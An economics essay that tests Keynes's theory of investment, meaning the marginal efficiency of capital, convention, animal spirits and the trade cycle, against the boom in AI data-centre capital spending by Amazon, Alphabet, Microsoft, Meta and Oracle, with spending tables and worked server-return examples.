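# Keynes's theory of investment and the AI data-centre boom: do changing expectations predict boom and bust in compute spending?

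## Who is building AI data centres and how much they spend

The British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that firms buy new capital according to what they expect it to earn over many years. He thought these expectations shift too much for interest rates to steady investment. The building of AI data centres since 2023 is a good case for testing the theory, because the sums are large and most of the returns lie in the future. An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses many thousands of processors and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. Its owner uses the processors to train AI models and answer users' requests, or rents them to someone who does.

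Five American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, was about $150 billion in 2023. They planned about $755 billion for 2026. Both totals come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which adds up figures from company filings and forecasts to calibrate a model of AI-driven growth. Whether spending continues at this scale, slows or collapses will largely determine the supply of compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models.

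### What the money buys

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. The company told investors that about 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The expensive part of an AI server is its AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Alphabet assumes that servers and networking equipment generally have a useful life of six years, and data centres seven to 40 years.

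Builders measure data centres by the electric power they draw. A one-gigawatt campus, which draws about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs roughly $41 billion, according to estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh cited by Wachter and Wachter. The total consists of $11 billion for the facility, $2 billion for substations, transmission and the grid connection, and $28 billion, a little over two thirds of the cost, for IT equipment (chips, networking and storage). S&P Global (2026) gives a lower figure of $25–30 billion per gigawatt in a March note, but it reflects costs in September 2025 and a data centre meant for running finished models, not training them. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, use a rule of thumb that the building accounts for one quarter of the cost and IT equipment for three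 quarters.

Most of the money goes on the equipment that becomes outdated fastest, though how fast is disputed. Before 2022 the big technology firms usually wrote off their servers over three or four years. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon then extended this in steps to five and a half or six years, which cut their combined depreciation (the yearly charge against profit for ageing assets) by more than $10 billion. In February 2025 Amazon shortened the period from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. Wachter and Wachter assume four years for AI capital. To break even, a $30 billion batch of servers has to earn back $5 billion a year if it lasts six years and $7.5 billion a year if it lasts four.

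### Who spends it

The five companies are usually called hyperscalers, meaning the few firms that run the largest cloud data centres, but people use the term loosely. Charles Fitzgerald, who has tracked this spending for a decade, complains in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* that Morgan Stanley counts 11 hyperscalers and Synergy Research 21. He follows only four and leaves out Oracle as too small, but Oracle's capex has grown faster than anyone's since 2024, and most counts now include it.

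Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI chips, estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by comparing top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. This unit is rough because real performance depends on the work a chip is doing.

Smaller companies own some of the rest. CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, known as neoclouds, build data centres and sell computing time, often to the hyperscalers themselves. xAI, the AI company that SpaceX bought in February 2026, builds for its own use. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of these five firms at about $17 billion in 2024 and around $40 billion in 2025, and expect about $95 billion in 2026. These figures can be added to the hyperscalers' totals without counting any server twice, because when Microsoft,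 for example, buys computing time from CoreWeave, it books the payment as a running cost rather than as capex.

Some leading AI developers appear in these figures mainly as renters of computing capacity. OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and Anthropic has committed to secure up to five gigawatts. Amazon pays the capital expenditure and bears much of the risk if these developers cannot pay. Other customers also use AI data centres, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI.

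China also has large builders, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that these four and the five American companies would together spend $957 billion on capex that year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Capital spending is unusually concentrated in a few companies. The five American hyperscalers accounted for 13% of all capex by companies in the S&P 500 index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028, according to forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026). If that happens, a change of mind by two or three management teams will show up in the national statistics.

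### The figures year by year

Wachter and Wachter's series runs as follows, in billions of dollars. The last column follows from their totals.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | −3% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | +51% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | +69% |
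| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | +44% |

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but total spending was flat the following year. According to Platformonomics, OpenAI's partner Microsoft raised its capex by 45% in calendar 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut theirs. Alphabet did not materially speed up its building until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Total spending began to surge in 2024, when it rose by half, and has grown faster each year since.

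The $755 billion plan, from the first half of 2026, is already out of date. Between January and October, Amazon raised its forecast for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. In October, Fitzgerald put the total for these three and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle brings the total for the five companies to roughly $800 billion.

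In the third quarter alone the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier: Amazon $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Alphabet's spending had risen every quarter from $24.0 billion a year before, and Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it grew from 23% of revenue to 40%. According to Epoch AI, capex at the five firms has been growing about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. The firms cannot sustain that for long without borrowing or issuing new shares. Microsoft was the only company to trim its plan for the year, by $5 billion to $170 billion, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying, "We still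 have demand that exceeds supply."

There is no official figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but no firm had filed a formal forecast when Wachter and Wachter compiled their table in June. They estimated a total of $1,090 billion by working firm by firm from signed contracts, leases and recent growth. Wall Street expected a similar total, $1.1 trillion, in September. Strategists at Goldman Sachs forecast $1.2 trillion, according to *Spending of AI giants set to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027* in the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). These forecasters read the same filings and listen to the same calls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

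### What the totals count and what they miss

By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five firms' total spending was equal to 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, and will reach 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. On the same figures, it was equal to 3.3% of US private fixed investment (what businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment and the like) in 2022, and will reach 13.7% in 2026 and 19.2% in 2027.

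These ratios are too high, as Wachter and Wachter partly acknowledge, because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by American figures. The United States holds about 55% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity, according to research that CIO Dive reported. If the same share of new spending went to the United States, the American part of the 2026 total would be about $415 billion, or 1.3% of GDP instead of 2.4%. This correction is crude, since the American share of new building may well be higher than its share of existing capacity.

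Aldasoro and colleagues avoid the problem by using official statistics on construction inside the United States and assuming that equipment costs three times as much as the building. They estimate that data-centre spending was about 0.5% of GDP in mid-2025, or about 1% including factories for chips and other IT hardware. The choice of measure affects how alarming the boom looks. Wachter and Wachter put 2025 spending just below the peak of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, at about 1.5% of GDP, and 2026 far above it. Aldasoro and colleagues call the rise in AI investment "not particularly large by historical standards", though their data stop before the near-doubling of 2026.

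Leaving out finance leases has the opposite effect and understates spending. A finance lease is a long contract that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of infrastructure this way in 2025, a quarter of its spending, but many charts omit these leases. On earnings calls, Microsoft counts new finance leases as capex, Meta counts only the repayments on them, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* therefore uses company filings to add up cash purchases and new finance leases for all five companies. Its 2025 total is nearly half a trillion dollars, compared with $381 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table.

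Even that count omits operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. In February 2026, the rating agency Moody's found about $662 billion of data-centre leases that hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). Meta owns only a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them when they open. Some of Oracle's customers pay for the chips in advance or bring their own, and Wachter and Wachter think the equipment going into Oracle's data centres may cost 1.3 to 2 times the company's reported capex at the peak.

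The table also overstates growth in 2026 because it mixes fiscal and calendar years. For Microsoft, whose year ends in June, and Oracle, whose year ends in May, it uses fiscal years up to 2025 but something close to the calendar year for 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 therefore covers about a year and a half for these firms. Based on the quarterly filings that Wachter and Wachter cite, Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025 and Oracle roughly $35 billion, rather than the $65 billion and $21 billion in the table. With the calendar-year figures, the 2025 total rises to a little over $410 billion and growth into 2026 falls from 98% to about 83%, which is still faster than in 2024 or 2025.

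Not all of the money is for AI, either. Amazon spent some $38 billion in 2025 on things other than AWS, including warehouses, trucks and satellites. None of the companies discloses how much of its capex goes into AI. As a rough estimate, if the $150 billion or so of 2022 and 2023 was ordinary business spending and that spending has stayed level, about $600 billion would be left for AI in 2026. The true figure could be some way higher, because part of the early spending was already for AI, or some way lower, because the ordinary business has grown since.

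Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion in April and said the main reason was higher component prices, so much of the increase would not buy extra compute.

The differences between these series affect the trend in spending less than the level. Epoch AI's consistent measure grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Readers can use almost any of these series to tell whether spending is rising or falling, as long as they use the same one throughout.

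### Boom, slowdown and bust

A boom here is a run of years in which spending on one kind of capital grows much faster than the economy. In a slowdown, spending still rises, but by a smaller percentage than before. A bust is a fall in yearly AI capital spending of at least a quarter from its peak, and a smaller fall is a decline.

On these definitions, the estimated spending of $1,090 billion in 2027 would already count as a slowdown, because growth would fall to 44% from 80% or more in 2026. Few people would notice, since spending would rise by about as many dollars as in 2026.

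A bust would be easy to notice as it happened, but spending might not fall back to its level before the boom. The companies do not report AI spending separately, so their total capex has to stand in for it, and the total will tend to fall by less than the AI part. If $600 billion of the $755 billion is for AI, a one-quarter cut in AI spending would lower the total by only about a fifth. A bust from $755 billion would bring the total down to about $566 billion or less, which could still be well above the 2025 level on any of the counts above. If spending first climbed to $1,090 billion in 2027, a fall to $800 billion would qualify as a bust and leave the five companies spending about as much as they do now.

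## How Keynes calculates whether an investment is worth making

A company that buys a server pays for it at once and gets its money back over several years, if at all. In chapter 11 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes starts from what the buyer expects the asset to earn and what a new one costs.

Keynes calls the expected earnings the prospective yield. This is the series of yearly returns, net of running costs such as electricity and repairs, that the buyer expects over the asset's life, written as Q1, Q2 and so on up to Qn for the last year. The cost is the supply price (C in the formula below), which is the price needed to get one more new unit produced. It can differ from the second-hand price of a similar asset. Someone deciding whether to order new Nvidia chips has to use what Nvidia would charge for them, whatever used chips sell for.

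The marginal efficiency of capital, m, is the discount rate at which the expected returns are worth exactly the supply price today:

C = Q1/(1+m) + Q2/(1+m)^2 + ... + Qn/(1+m)^n

Discounting accounts for money being worth less the later it is received. At 10% a year, 110 received in one year is worth 100 today, and so is 121 received in two years. Finance textbooks call m the internal rate of return. Keynes acknowledged that the American economist Irving Fisher had defined the same quantity in 1930 as the "rate of return over cost".

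Every Q is a forecast, and "marginal" means the forecast is about one more unit. So m depends on what Alphabet expects its next data centre to earn, even if the ones it built in 2020 have been very profitable.

### A server that costs 100

Suppose a server costs 100 and its owner expects it to earn 30 a year, after running costs, for five years, after which it is worthless. The equation then gives m as about 15.2%. Discounted at that rate, the five payments are worth 26.0, 22.6, 19.6, 17.0 and 14.8 today, which add up to 100. This rate is much lower than 30% because part of each payment replaces the money spent on the server.

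The owner then compares m with the interest rate, which is what it pays on borrowed money or gives up by not lending its own. If the rate is 6%, a server with an m of 15.2% is worth buying. Keynes also gives a second test, in which the owner discounts the expected returns at the market interest rate to find the most a buyer should pay, which he calls the demand price. At 6%, the server's demand price is 126.4 and it costs 100, so both tests give the same answer here.

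Depreciation is not one of the running costs, because C already includes the full price of the server. Amazon's reported profits changed when it shortened the accounting life of some equipment, but m would change only if Amazon also expected the equipment to earn money for less time.

### Why the next server earns less

If servers return 15.2% and the interest rate is 6%, companies will order more servers. Keynes gives two reasons why m falls as they order more. More servers mean more computing time for sale, which lowers the expected income from each server. The extra orders also strain the factories that make servers, which raises the supply price. He thought that rising production costs usually matter more in the short run, and falling expected income more over longer periods.

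In the example, if heavy ordering raises the price of a server to 110, m falls from 15.2% to 11.3%. If the extra capacity also cuts expected income from 30 to 27, m falls to 7.2%. Orders continue until m falls to the interest rate. The higher component prices behind Meta's increased spending forecast are an example of the price effect.

Keynes lists how much investment would take place at each value of m, and calls this list the schedule of the marginal efficiency of capital, or the investment demand-schedule. He borrows an illustration from his teacher Alfred Marshall, in which hat-makers would keep some machines even if interest were 20%, and would use more at 10%, more again at 6%, and still more at 3%. Keynes draws up a schedule for each type of capital and adds them together to get one for the whole economy.

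Two events can therefore lower m. More investment moves companies down an existing schedule, as in the hat trade, while worse expectations lower the whole schedule, so that m is lower at every quantity of investment. Keynes makes this needlessly hard to follow because he often writes "the marginal efficiency of capital" when he means the schedule, as he admits in a footnote to chapter 22.

Rising production costs also restrain investment. If expectations improve when factories are already busy, some of the extra demand raises prices instead of the number of machines built. Keynes argues in chapter 18 that this limits how far investment swings when business psychology changes or a great invention appears, though perhaps more when investment is rising than when it is falling.

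### Changes in expectations and changes in interest rates

Small revisions to the forecast have large effects on m. In the table, the server always costs 100 and only its owner's expectations change.

| Expected net income | m | Value today at 6% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a year for five years | 15.2% | 126.4 |
| 24 a year for five years | 6.4% | 101.1 |
| 30 a year for four years | 7.7% | 104.0 |
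| 24 a year for four years | −1.6% | 83.2 |

Cutting expected income by 20% lowers m by 8.8 percentage points, and losing the fifth year's income lowers it by 7.5. If both happen, the server earns 96 in total and never repays its cost.

These figures are for income after running costs. If the server brings in 40 a year and costs 10 a year to run, a one-fifth fall in revenue cuts net income by more than a quarter, from 30 to 22, because the electricity bill stays the same. This lowers m to about 3.3%.

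If expectations stay the same and the interest rate rises from 6% to 6.25%, the usual quarter-point step for a central bank, the value of the original server falls from 126.4 to 125.5, or 0.7%. Cutting the expected yearly income of $30 by about 20 cents would lower the value by the same amount. Losing a fifth of expected income narrows the gap between m and the interest rate by as much as about 35 quarter-point rises would.

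The server in this example starts with a margin of nine points, so a quarter-point rise in interest makes little difference to it. In Keynes's theory, companies keep ordering until that margin is gone, so a quarter of a point does matter for the last server they order. But such a rise still reduces total orders much less than the drop in the whole schedule does. If, for illustration, each extra $50 billion of yearly orders lowered m by one point, a quarter-point rise in interest would cut orders by $12.5 billion, while an 8.8-point drop in the schedule would cut them by $440 billion. A steeper or flatter schedule would change both numbers in the same proportion.

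A better objection is that this compares a large change in expectations with a small change in the interest rate. If the rate rose by five points, from 6% to 11%, the server's value would fall by 12%. That is still less than the 20% it loses when expected income falls by 20%, but it is no longer trivial. The arithmetic shows how sensitive m is to a forecast, but evidence is needed to establish how often companies revise their forecasts for AI equipment by 20%.

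Interest rates matter more for assets that last longer. If a building earns the same amount every year for 30 years, a rise in the interest rate from 6% to 6.25% lowers its value by 2.6%, nearly four times the effect on the server. Most of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment with a short life. By this calculation, a change in interest rates affects the value of the chips less than the value of the building, but a wrong forecast of the next few years' earnings affects it more.

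### Competition from equipment that does not exist yet

Keynes thought the worst confusion about m came from looking only at what capital earns now and ignoring what it will earn over the rest of its life. Equipment made today will have to compete with later equipment that may produce the same thing more cheaply. The owners of the newer equipment can profit at a lower price, and they will expand output until the price falls to that level. Owners of older equipment then have to accept the lower price too.

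The argument fits AI chips well. A chip may work perfectly for ten years, but a newer one may supply the same computing time with less electricity and at a lower purchase price. As newer chips spread, the owner of the older chip earns less each year from selling its computing time, while its power bill stays the same. Once the revenue no longer covers the cost of running the chip, the owner does better to switch it off.

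Suppose the server earns 30 in its first year, as before, but competition from newer models cuts its earnings by a fifth every year. It earns 30, 24, 19.2, 15.4 and 12.3, a total of just under 101, and its m is about 0.3%. The server would have to earn 42 in the first year to bring m back to 15.2%. Someone who looked only at the first year's accounts would see a 30% return on cost for both this server and the original, and could not tell them apart.

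Buyers do not have to be sure that better chips are coming. Keynes says m falls as soon as they foresee such developments "as probable, or even as possible". But progress in chips need not depress investment. If demand for computing grows faster than supply, the price may hold up and the old chips may go on earning well. A cheaper new generation also has a lower supply price, which raises m for its buyers. People who bought earlier without allowing for the new generation bear the loss.

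Expected changes in prices and interest rates also move the schedule by changing expected returns. If businesses expect general inflation, they expect to sell their output for more money, and the schedule rises. If they expect interest rates to fall, it drops, because some later competitors will finance their equipment more cheaply and can accept a lower return. Keynes thought this second effect was small.

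### Borrower's risk and lender's risk

In practice, companies want m to exceed the interest rate by some margin, and Keynes distinguishes two risks that widen this margin.

Borrower's risk is the investor's own doubt about whether the returns will arrive, and it exists even when a company spends its own cash. Lender's risk is the chance that the borrower will not repay, either because the investment disappoints or because the borrower escapes the obligation, possibly by legal means. Keynes pointed out that borrowing makes investors allow for part of the same risk twice. The lender charges more interest because the venture might fail, and the borrower still wants compensation for that possibility on top of the extra interest.

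Suppose the interest rate on a safe loan is 4%, and a company wants three more percentage points to make a risky purchase worthwhile. If it uses its own money, it will buy anything with an m above 7%. If it has to borrow, and the lender adds two points for the risk of default, m must be above 9%. The server that lasts only four years has an m of 7.7%, so the company would buy it with its own money but not with a loan.

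Keynes makes an exception for borrowers strong and wealthy enough to offer a lender exceptional security. Microsoft or Alphabet can borrow on terms close to those of such a borrower. A smaller company that borrows to buy chips and has little else to pledge faces both borrower's and lender's risk in full. As capital spending outgrows the cash the large companies generate, lender's risk will affect more of the build-out than it did in 2023.

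In chapter 12, Keynes notes that the owner of a building can pass much of the risk to the occupier through a long lease. A developer that leases a data centre to a large technology company for 15 years has a fairly secure prospective yield, but the tenant takes on the uncertainty about demand for AI because it must pay rent whether or not it needs the space.

Doubt can also lower the Qs, the expected returns. Keynes says that the state of confidence, meaning how firmly people hold their best forecast, affects investment through the schedule and not as a separate influence. In a numerical example, an analyst can account for a given doubt by reducing the expected returns or by requiring a higher rate of return, but doing both counts the doubt twice.

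Keynes thought that borrowers and lenders tend to underestimate these risks during a boom. The hurdle then falls even if the central bank does nothing.

### What he says about interest rates

Keynes thought that interest rates affect investment, although people sometimes assume he did not. His theory depends on this, since the interest rate fixes the point on the schedule at which companies stop investing. At the end of chapter 12 he says that in normal circumstances it has "a great, though not a decisive, influence". He is more exact in chapter 13, where he says that a lower rate should increase investment, other things being equal, but will not if the schedule is falling faster than the rate.

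Keynes had become "somewhat sceptical" of relying on monetary policy alone, because he expected the swings in m to be too great for "any practicable changes in the rate of interest" to offset. The server that earns 24 a year for four years is an extreme case. Its m is negative, so it would not be worth buying even at zero interest. Keynes thought that cutting interest rates might likewise fail for a time after a crash, but would help greatly once confidence began to return and was probably necessary for a recovery.

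Keynes accepted that a high interest rate works much better against a boom than a low one against a slump, but he still opposed using it. A rate high enough to stop investors who expect a 15% return would also stop many sensible projects that would return 5% or 6%. He argued that American rates in 1929 were already holding back ordinary investment but had little effect in the fields where speculators were excited. In his 1931 lecture *Unemployment as a World Problem*, he had described an "extraordinary willingness to borrow" for new investment at very high interest during the 1920s.

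His earlier writings put even more weight on interest rates. The Levy Institute (2024), an American economic research centre, quotes his 1930 call for central banks to take "deliberate and vigorous action" to lower rates. He wrote that nobody need admit that the banking system could not control investment unless that failed. Geoff Tily, in *Keynes's monetary theory of interest*, quotes a 1931 letter in which Keynes gave too high a rate of interest as his "fundamental explanation" of the slump. Tily argues that control of long-term rates stayed central to Keynes's programme after 1936. The 1930 appeal and the 1931 letter cannot settle that, because both came before the *General Theory*. In chapter 12 of that book, Keynes seems less confident about using interest rates to control investment than he was in 1930, but he is far from indifferent to them.

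In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article published a year after the book, Keynes gave the interest rate and opinions about future yield equal roles in setting the prices of capital assets. Producers make more of those assets when the prices exceed the cost of production. He added that the two influences usually worsen together, because people who turn gloomy about future returns also prefer to hold cash, which pushes interest rates up. A rise in borrowing costs during a slump may therefore be partly a result of the collapse in expectations, and anyone testing the theory has to separate the effects of the two.

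Companies may not always decide by calculation. The Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti, in *The Marginal Efficiency of Investment*, finds two sources of investment in Keynes, careful economic calculation and the spontaneous urge to act that Keynes called "animal spirits". The formula describes investment that comes from calculation. A technology company that builds because its managers feel they must may not have solved for m. An outsider can still work out what the data centres would have to earn to justify the spending, and compare that with what they are likely to earn.

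Keynes presented his view of the relative size of these forces as a judgement, and said that only experience could show how far interest rates can be used to manage investment. His view is compatible with higher rates reducing spending on AI data centres by a few per cent, but it would count against him if that spending rose and fell with interest rates while expectations of what the equipment would earn hardly changed.

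## Why Keynes expects booms to end suddenly

Keynes's calculation needs a forecast for every year of an asset's life, but he thought people had almost no basis for forecasting the later years. In chapter 12 of the *General Theory*, he says that what we know about the yield in ten years of a railway, a copper mine, a textile factory, an Atlantic liner or a building in the City of London "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing", and that five years ahead may be no better. Firms still have to decide whether to invest, and Keynes thought the way they decide could keep investment steady for years and then let it collapse with little warning.

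### Assuming that the present will continue

A firm knows fairly well what its equipment earns today, so it gives today's earnings more weight in its forecast than they deserve, and departs from them only where it has a definite reason to expect a change. Keynes calls this a convention. Nobody thinks present conditions will last, but as long as everyone else reasons the same way, a shareholder only has to worry about the next few months' news and can hope to sell before much goes wrong. On this account, a cloud company whose new servers are full in their first month will tend to forecast full servers in year four.

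The state of confidence also matters. Suppose two companies both expect a server to earn 30 a year, one because it has signed contracts and the other because servers earn that now. After a disappointing quarter, the company with contracts may barely change its forecast, while the other may halve it. Keynes thought confidence was weak when people expected large changes but could not say what form they would take, much as they do with AI.

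In his 1937 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Keynes distinguished uncertainty from known odds. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but can work out the odds. Keynes saw no scientific basis for assigning any probability to a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. People cope, he wrote, by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, assuming that current prices already reflect the future correctly, and copying everyone else, who may know more. Because copying makes opinion uniform without adding knowledge, few people have their own reasons to keep the common view when something casts doubt on it, so it can change violently.

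Some capital is less exposed to this. Keynes notes that compound interest and obsolescence often make the next few years account for most of an asset's value, and those years are easier to forecast. At 6% interest, the first two years provide 44% of the present value of a server that earns the same amount each year for five years, but only 13% of the value of a building that does so for thirty. AI chips therefore depend much less than a Victorian railway did on guesses about the distant future. But their value also depends on how soon better chips will make them obsolete, and in 1937 Keynes listed the obsolescence of new inventions among the things nobody can calculate.

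### Why share prices do not correct the mistake

Keynes thought that most professional investors could not be relied on to notice when share prices had gone too high and bring them down by selling, because they made more money by guessing what other people were about to think. For example, it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share that you think is worth 30 if you also think it will sell for 20 in three months.

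Keynes compares professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, rather than picking the faces that they or most people find prettiest. An investor who instead holds good shares for many years needs more money of their own, cannot safely borrow as much, and is judged harshly if the early results are bad.

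Keynes used "speculation" to mean guessing the market's mood and "enterprise" to mean forecasting what assets will yield over their whole lives. He thought the risk of speculation dominating enterprise grew as stock markets became better organised, though he did not think it always dominated.

Share prices affect building because nobody has reason to build a new business for more than it costs to buy a similar existing one. But even a project that looks extravagant is worth starting if its founders can sell the shares at an immediate profit. A high share price therefore encourages investment in the same way as a low interest rate. Keynes adds in a footnote to *Notes on the Trade Cycle*, chapter 22 of the *General Theory*, that managers often have to go along with the market even when they know better. This pressure should be weaker at Microsoft than at a neocloud that has to raise new money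 every year.

Keynes points out that a loss of confidence among either speculators or lenders is enough to cause a collapse, but both must regain it for a recovery.

### Animal spirits

Keynes thought that even an investor who never looked at the share price would rarely find enough in the figures to justify building something. He believed that people who build anyway are driven by animal spirits, the urge to act that Pasinetti contrasts with calculation. In Keynes's view, a new business relies on exact calculation only a little more than an expedition to the South Pole does. If optimism falters and only the calculation remains, he wrote, enterprise will "fade and die".

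Economists disagree about whether this urge is irrational. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who revived the phrase in their 2009 book *Animal Spirits*, use it for the noneconomic motives that they think Adam Smith's followers ignored. They write in McKinsey's *How animal spirits destabilize economies* that people are sometimes "irrational, wrong, shortsighted, or evil". The judge Richard Posner called this a misreading in his review of the book, The New Republic's *Animal Spirits*. He argued that Keynes's passage is about the danger that people will freeze in the face of uncertainty, and that Keynes was not asking anyone to damp down their spirits.

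Dow and Dow (2011), in *Animal Spirits Revisited*, take a similar view from a different starting point. If reason and evidence cannot settle whether to invest, someone who also acts on instinct has not made an error of reasoning. They conclude that Keynes saw animal spirits as neither rational nor irrational. Other economists have moved further from Keynes. Togati (2021), in *On two recent attempts to introduce animal spirits in macroeconomics*, explains that Roger Farmer uses "animal spirits" to mean beliefs that come true because people hold them.

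In *"Animal Spirits" in John Maynard Keynes's General Theory*, the economist Ingo Barens (2011) doubts that the phrase "animal spirits" explains much. Keynes uses it three times, all within about a page, and Barens complains that Keynes never says at what stage the spirits affect the decision to invest. An entrepreneur who allowed for the chance of ruin when valuing a project has no obvious reason to forget about it afterwards. Barens thinks "animal spirits" is just an eloquent way of saying "state of confidence".

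Posner and the Dows have the better case about what Keynes meant by "animal spirits", since he warned readers not to conclude that everything depends on waves of irrational psychology. But in chapter 22 he blames crises partly on share buyers who do not know what they are buying, so Akerlof and Shiller are closer to him on booms than Posner allows. The dispute matters less for a test on data centres, because a company can reason well and still base its forecast on very little evidence.

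*Animal Spirits and Organisation* (Dow, 2014) distinguishes between expanding capacity and innovating. When firms expand capacity, Dow argues, their animal spirits depend mainly on how optimistic they are about demand and how uncertain the future looks. When they innovate, a more lasting willingness to face uncertainty matters more. A company that orders servers because its existing ones are full is expanding capacity, while one that orders them for products nobody has sold yet is closer to innovating. On Dow's account, the second company's spending may hold up better when optimism fades.

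### How a boom turns into a slump

In *Keynes's Theories of the Business Cycle*, Bortz (2021) counts six theories in Keynes's writings from 1913 onwards, and finds that changing expectations of profit drive the cycle in all of them. Keynes only sketches his theory in *Notes on the Trade Cycle*, where he says that a full account would take a book and a close examination of the facts. He also says there that he has in mind the typical industrial cycle of the nineteenth century.

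Late in a boom, capital is becoming abundant, new equipment costs more to produce, and interest rates have probably risen. These should all discourage investment, but optimism about future yields outweighs them. Much of the recent investment is earning a reasonable return, so firms see no reason in their accounts to stop investing.

Then people begin to doubt the forecasts, perhaps because current earnings slip as more new equipment comes into use, or because buyers start to think equipment will be cheaper to produce later. The doubt spreads quickly because the forecasts were based on so little evidence and many shareholders were planning to sell before everyone else. The marginal efficiency of capital collapses, most of all for the kinds of capital that led the boom.

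Keynes thought a sudden collapse in expected yields was a more typical cause of such crises than rising interest rates, which economists had usually blamed. He agreed that rising rates could make a crisis worse and might occasionally start one, but he thought the rush for cash, which pushes rates up, mostly came after the collapse. If he is right, earnings forecasts should fall before borrowing costs jump.

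Keynes illustrates the mistake with investments that will yield 2% if the economy stays at full employment. During the boom, businesses make them expecting 6%. When they become disillusioned, they make an "error of pessimism" and expect the same investments to yield less than nothing. New investment collapses, people lose their jobs, and in the depressed economy the investments do yield less than nothing. Keynes remarks that a country can be short of houses while nobody can afford to live in the ones it has.

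With short-lived equipment, a small change in the forecast can produce this whole swing. If a server costs 100 and lasts five years, it must earn a net income of 23.7 a year to return 6% and 21.2 to return 2%. Below 20, the owner loses money. A cut of about 16% in expected income therefore lowers the expected return from the 6% of Keynes's boom to the loss of his slump. For a building that lasts 30 years, expected income would have to fall by more than half.

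Keynes's account of self-fulfilling pessimism applies less neatly to AI. It works through national income, and spending on American data centres is probably too small a share of GDP for a drop in that spending to cause mass unemployment by itself. A narrower version is possible, because some buyers of computing time depend on investors' money and would have to buy less if those investors became pessimistic.

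While expectations stay this low, rate cuts do little. Falling share prices also make shareholders spend less, which lowers sales further. Recovery depends on confidence returning, and Keynes thought no central bank could force this. He still expected slumps to be fairly regular in length, lasting three to five years.

In Keynes's account, before investment can recover, equipment has to wear out or go out of date until it is scarce enough to promise a good return again. How long this takes depends on how long the equipment lasts and how fast the economy normally grows. Firms also have to clear their surplus stocks of goods. Holding surplus stocks usually costs at least 10% of their value a year, so owners cut prices and production until the stocks are gone, within three to five years at most. Keynes thought this had delayed the American recovery in the 1930s, because clearing the stocks took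 about two years and offset much of President Roosevelt's new spending during that time.

The same reasoning suggests a shorter slump for AI chips if demand keeps growing. Suppose a boom leaves companies with 150 servers and profitable work for 100, and that a fifth of the servers drop out of use each year. If the companies order no new servers, the surplus lasts a little under two years when demand is flat, but only one year when demand grows by 20% a year.

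If one in thirty buildings dropped out of use each year, a similar surplus of buildings would last about twelve years with flat demand and just under two if demand grew 20% a year. These are only the times until the equipment would become scarce again, and companies that had just lost money might wait longer before ordering.

### Why he opposed raising interest rates

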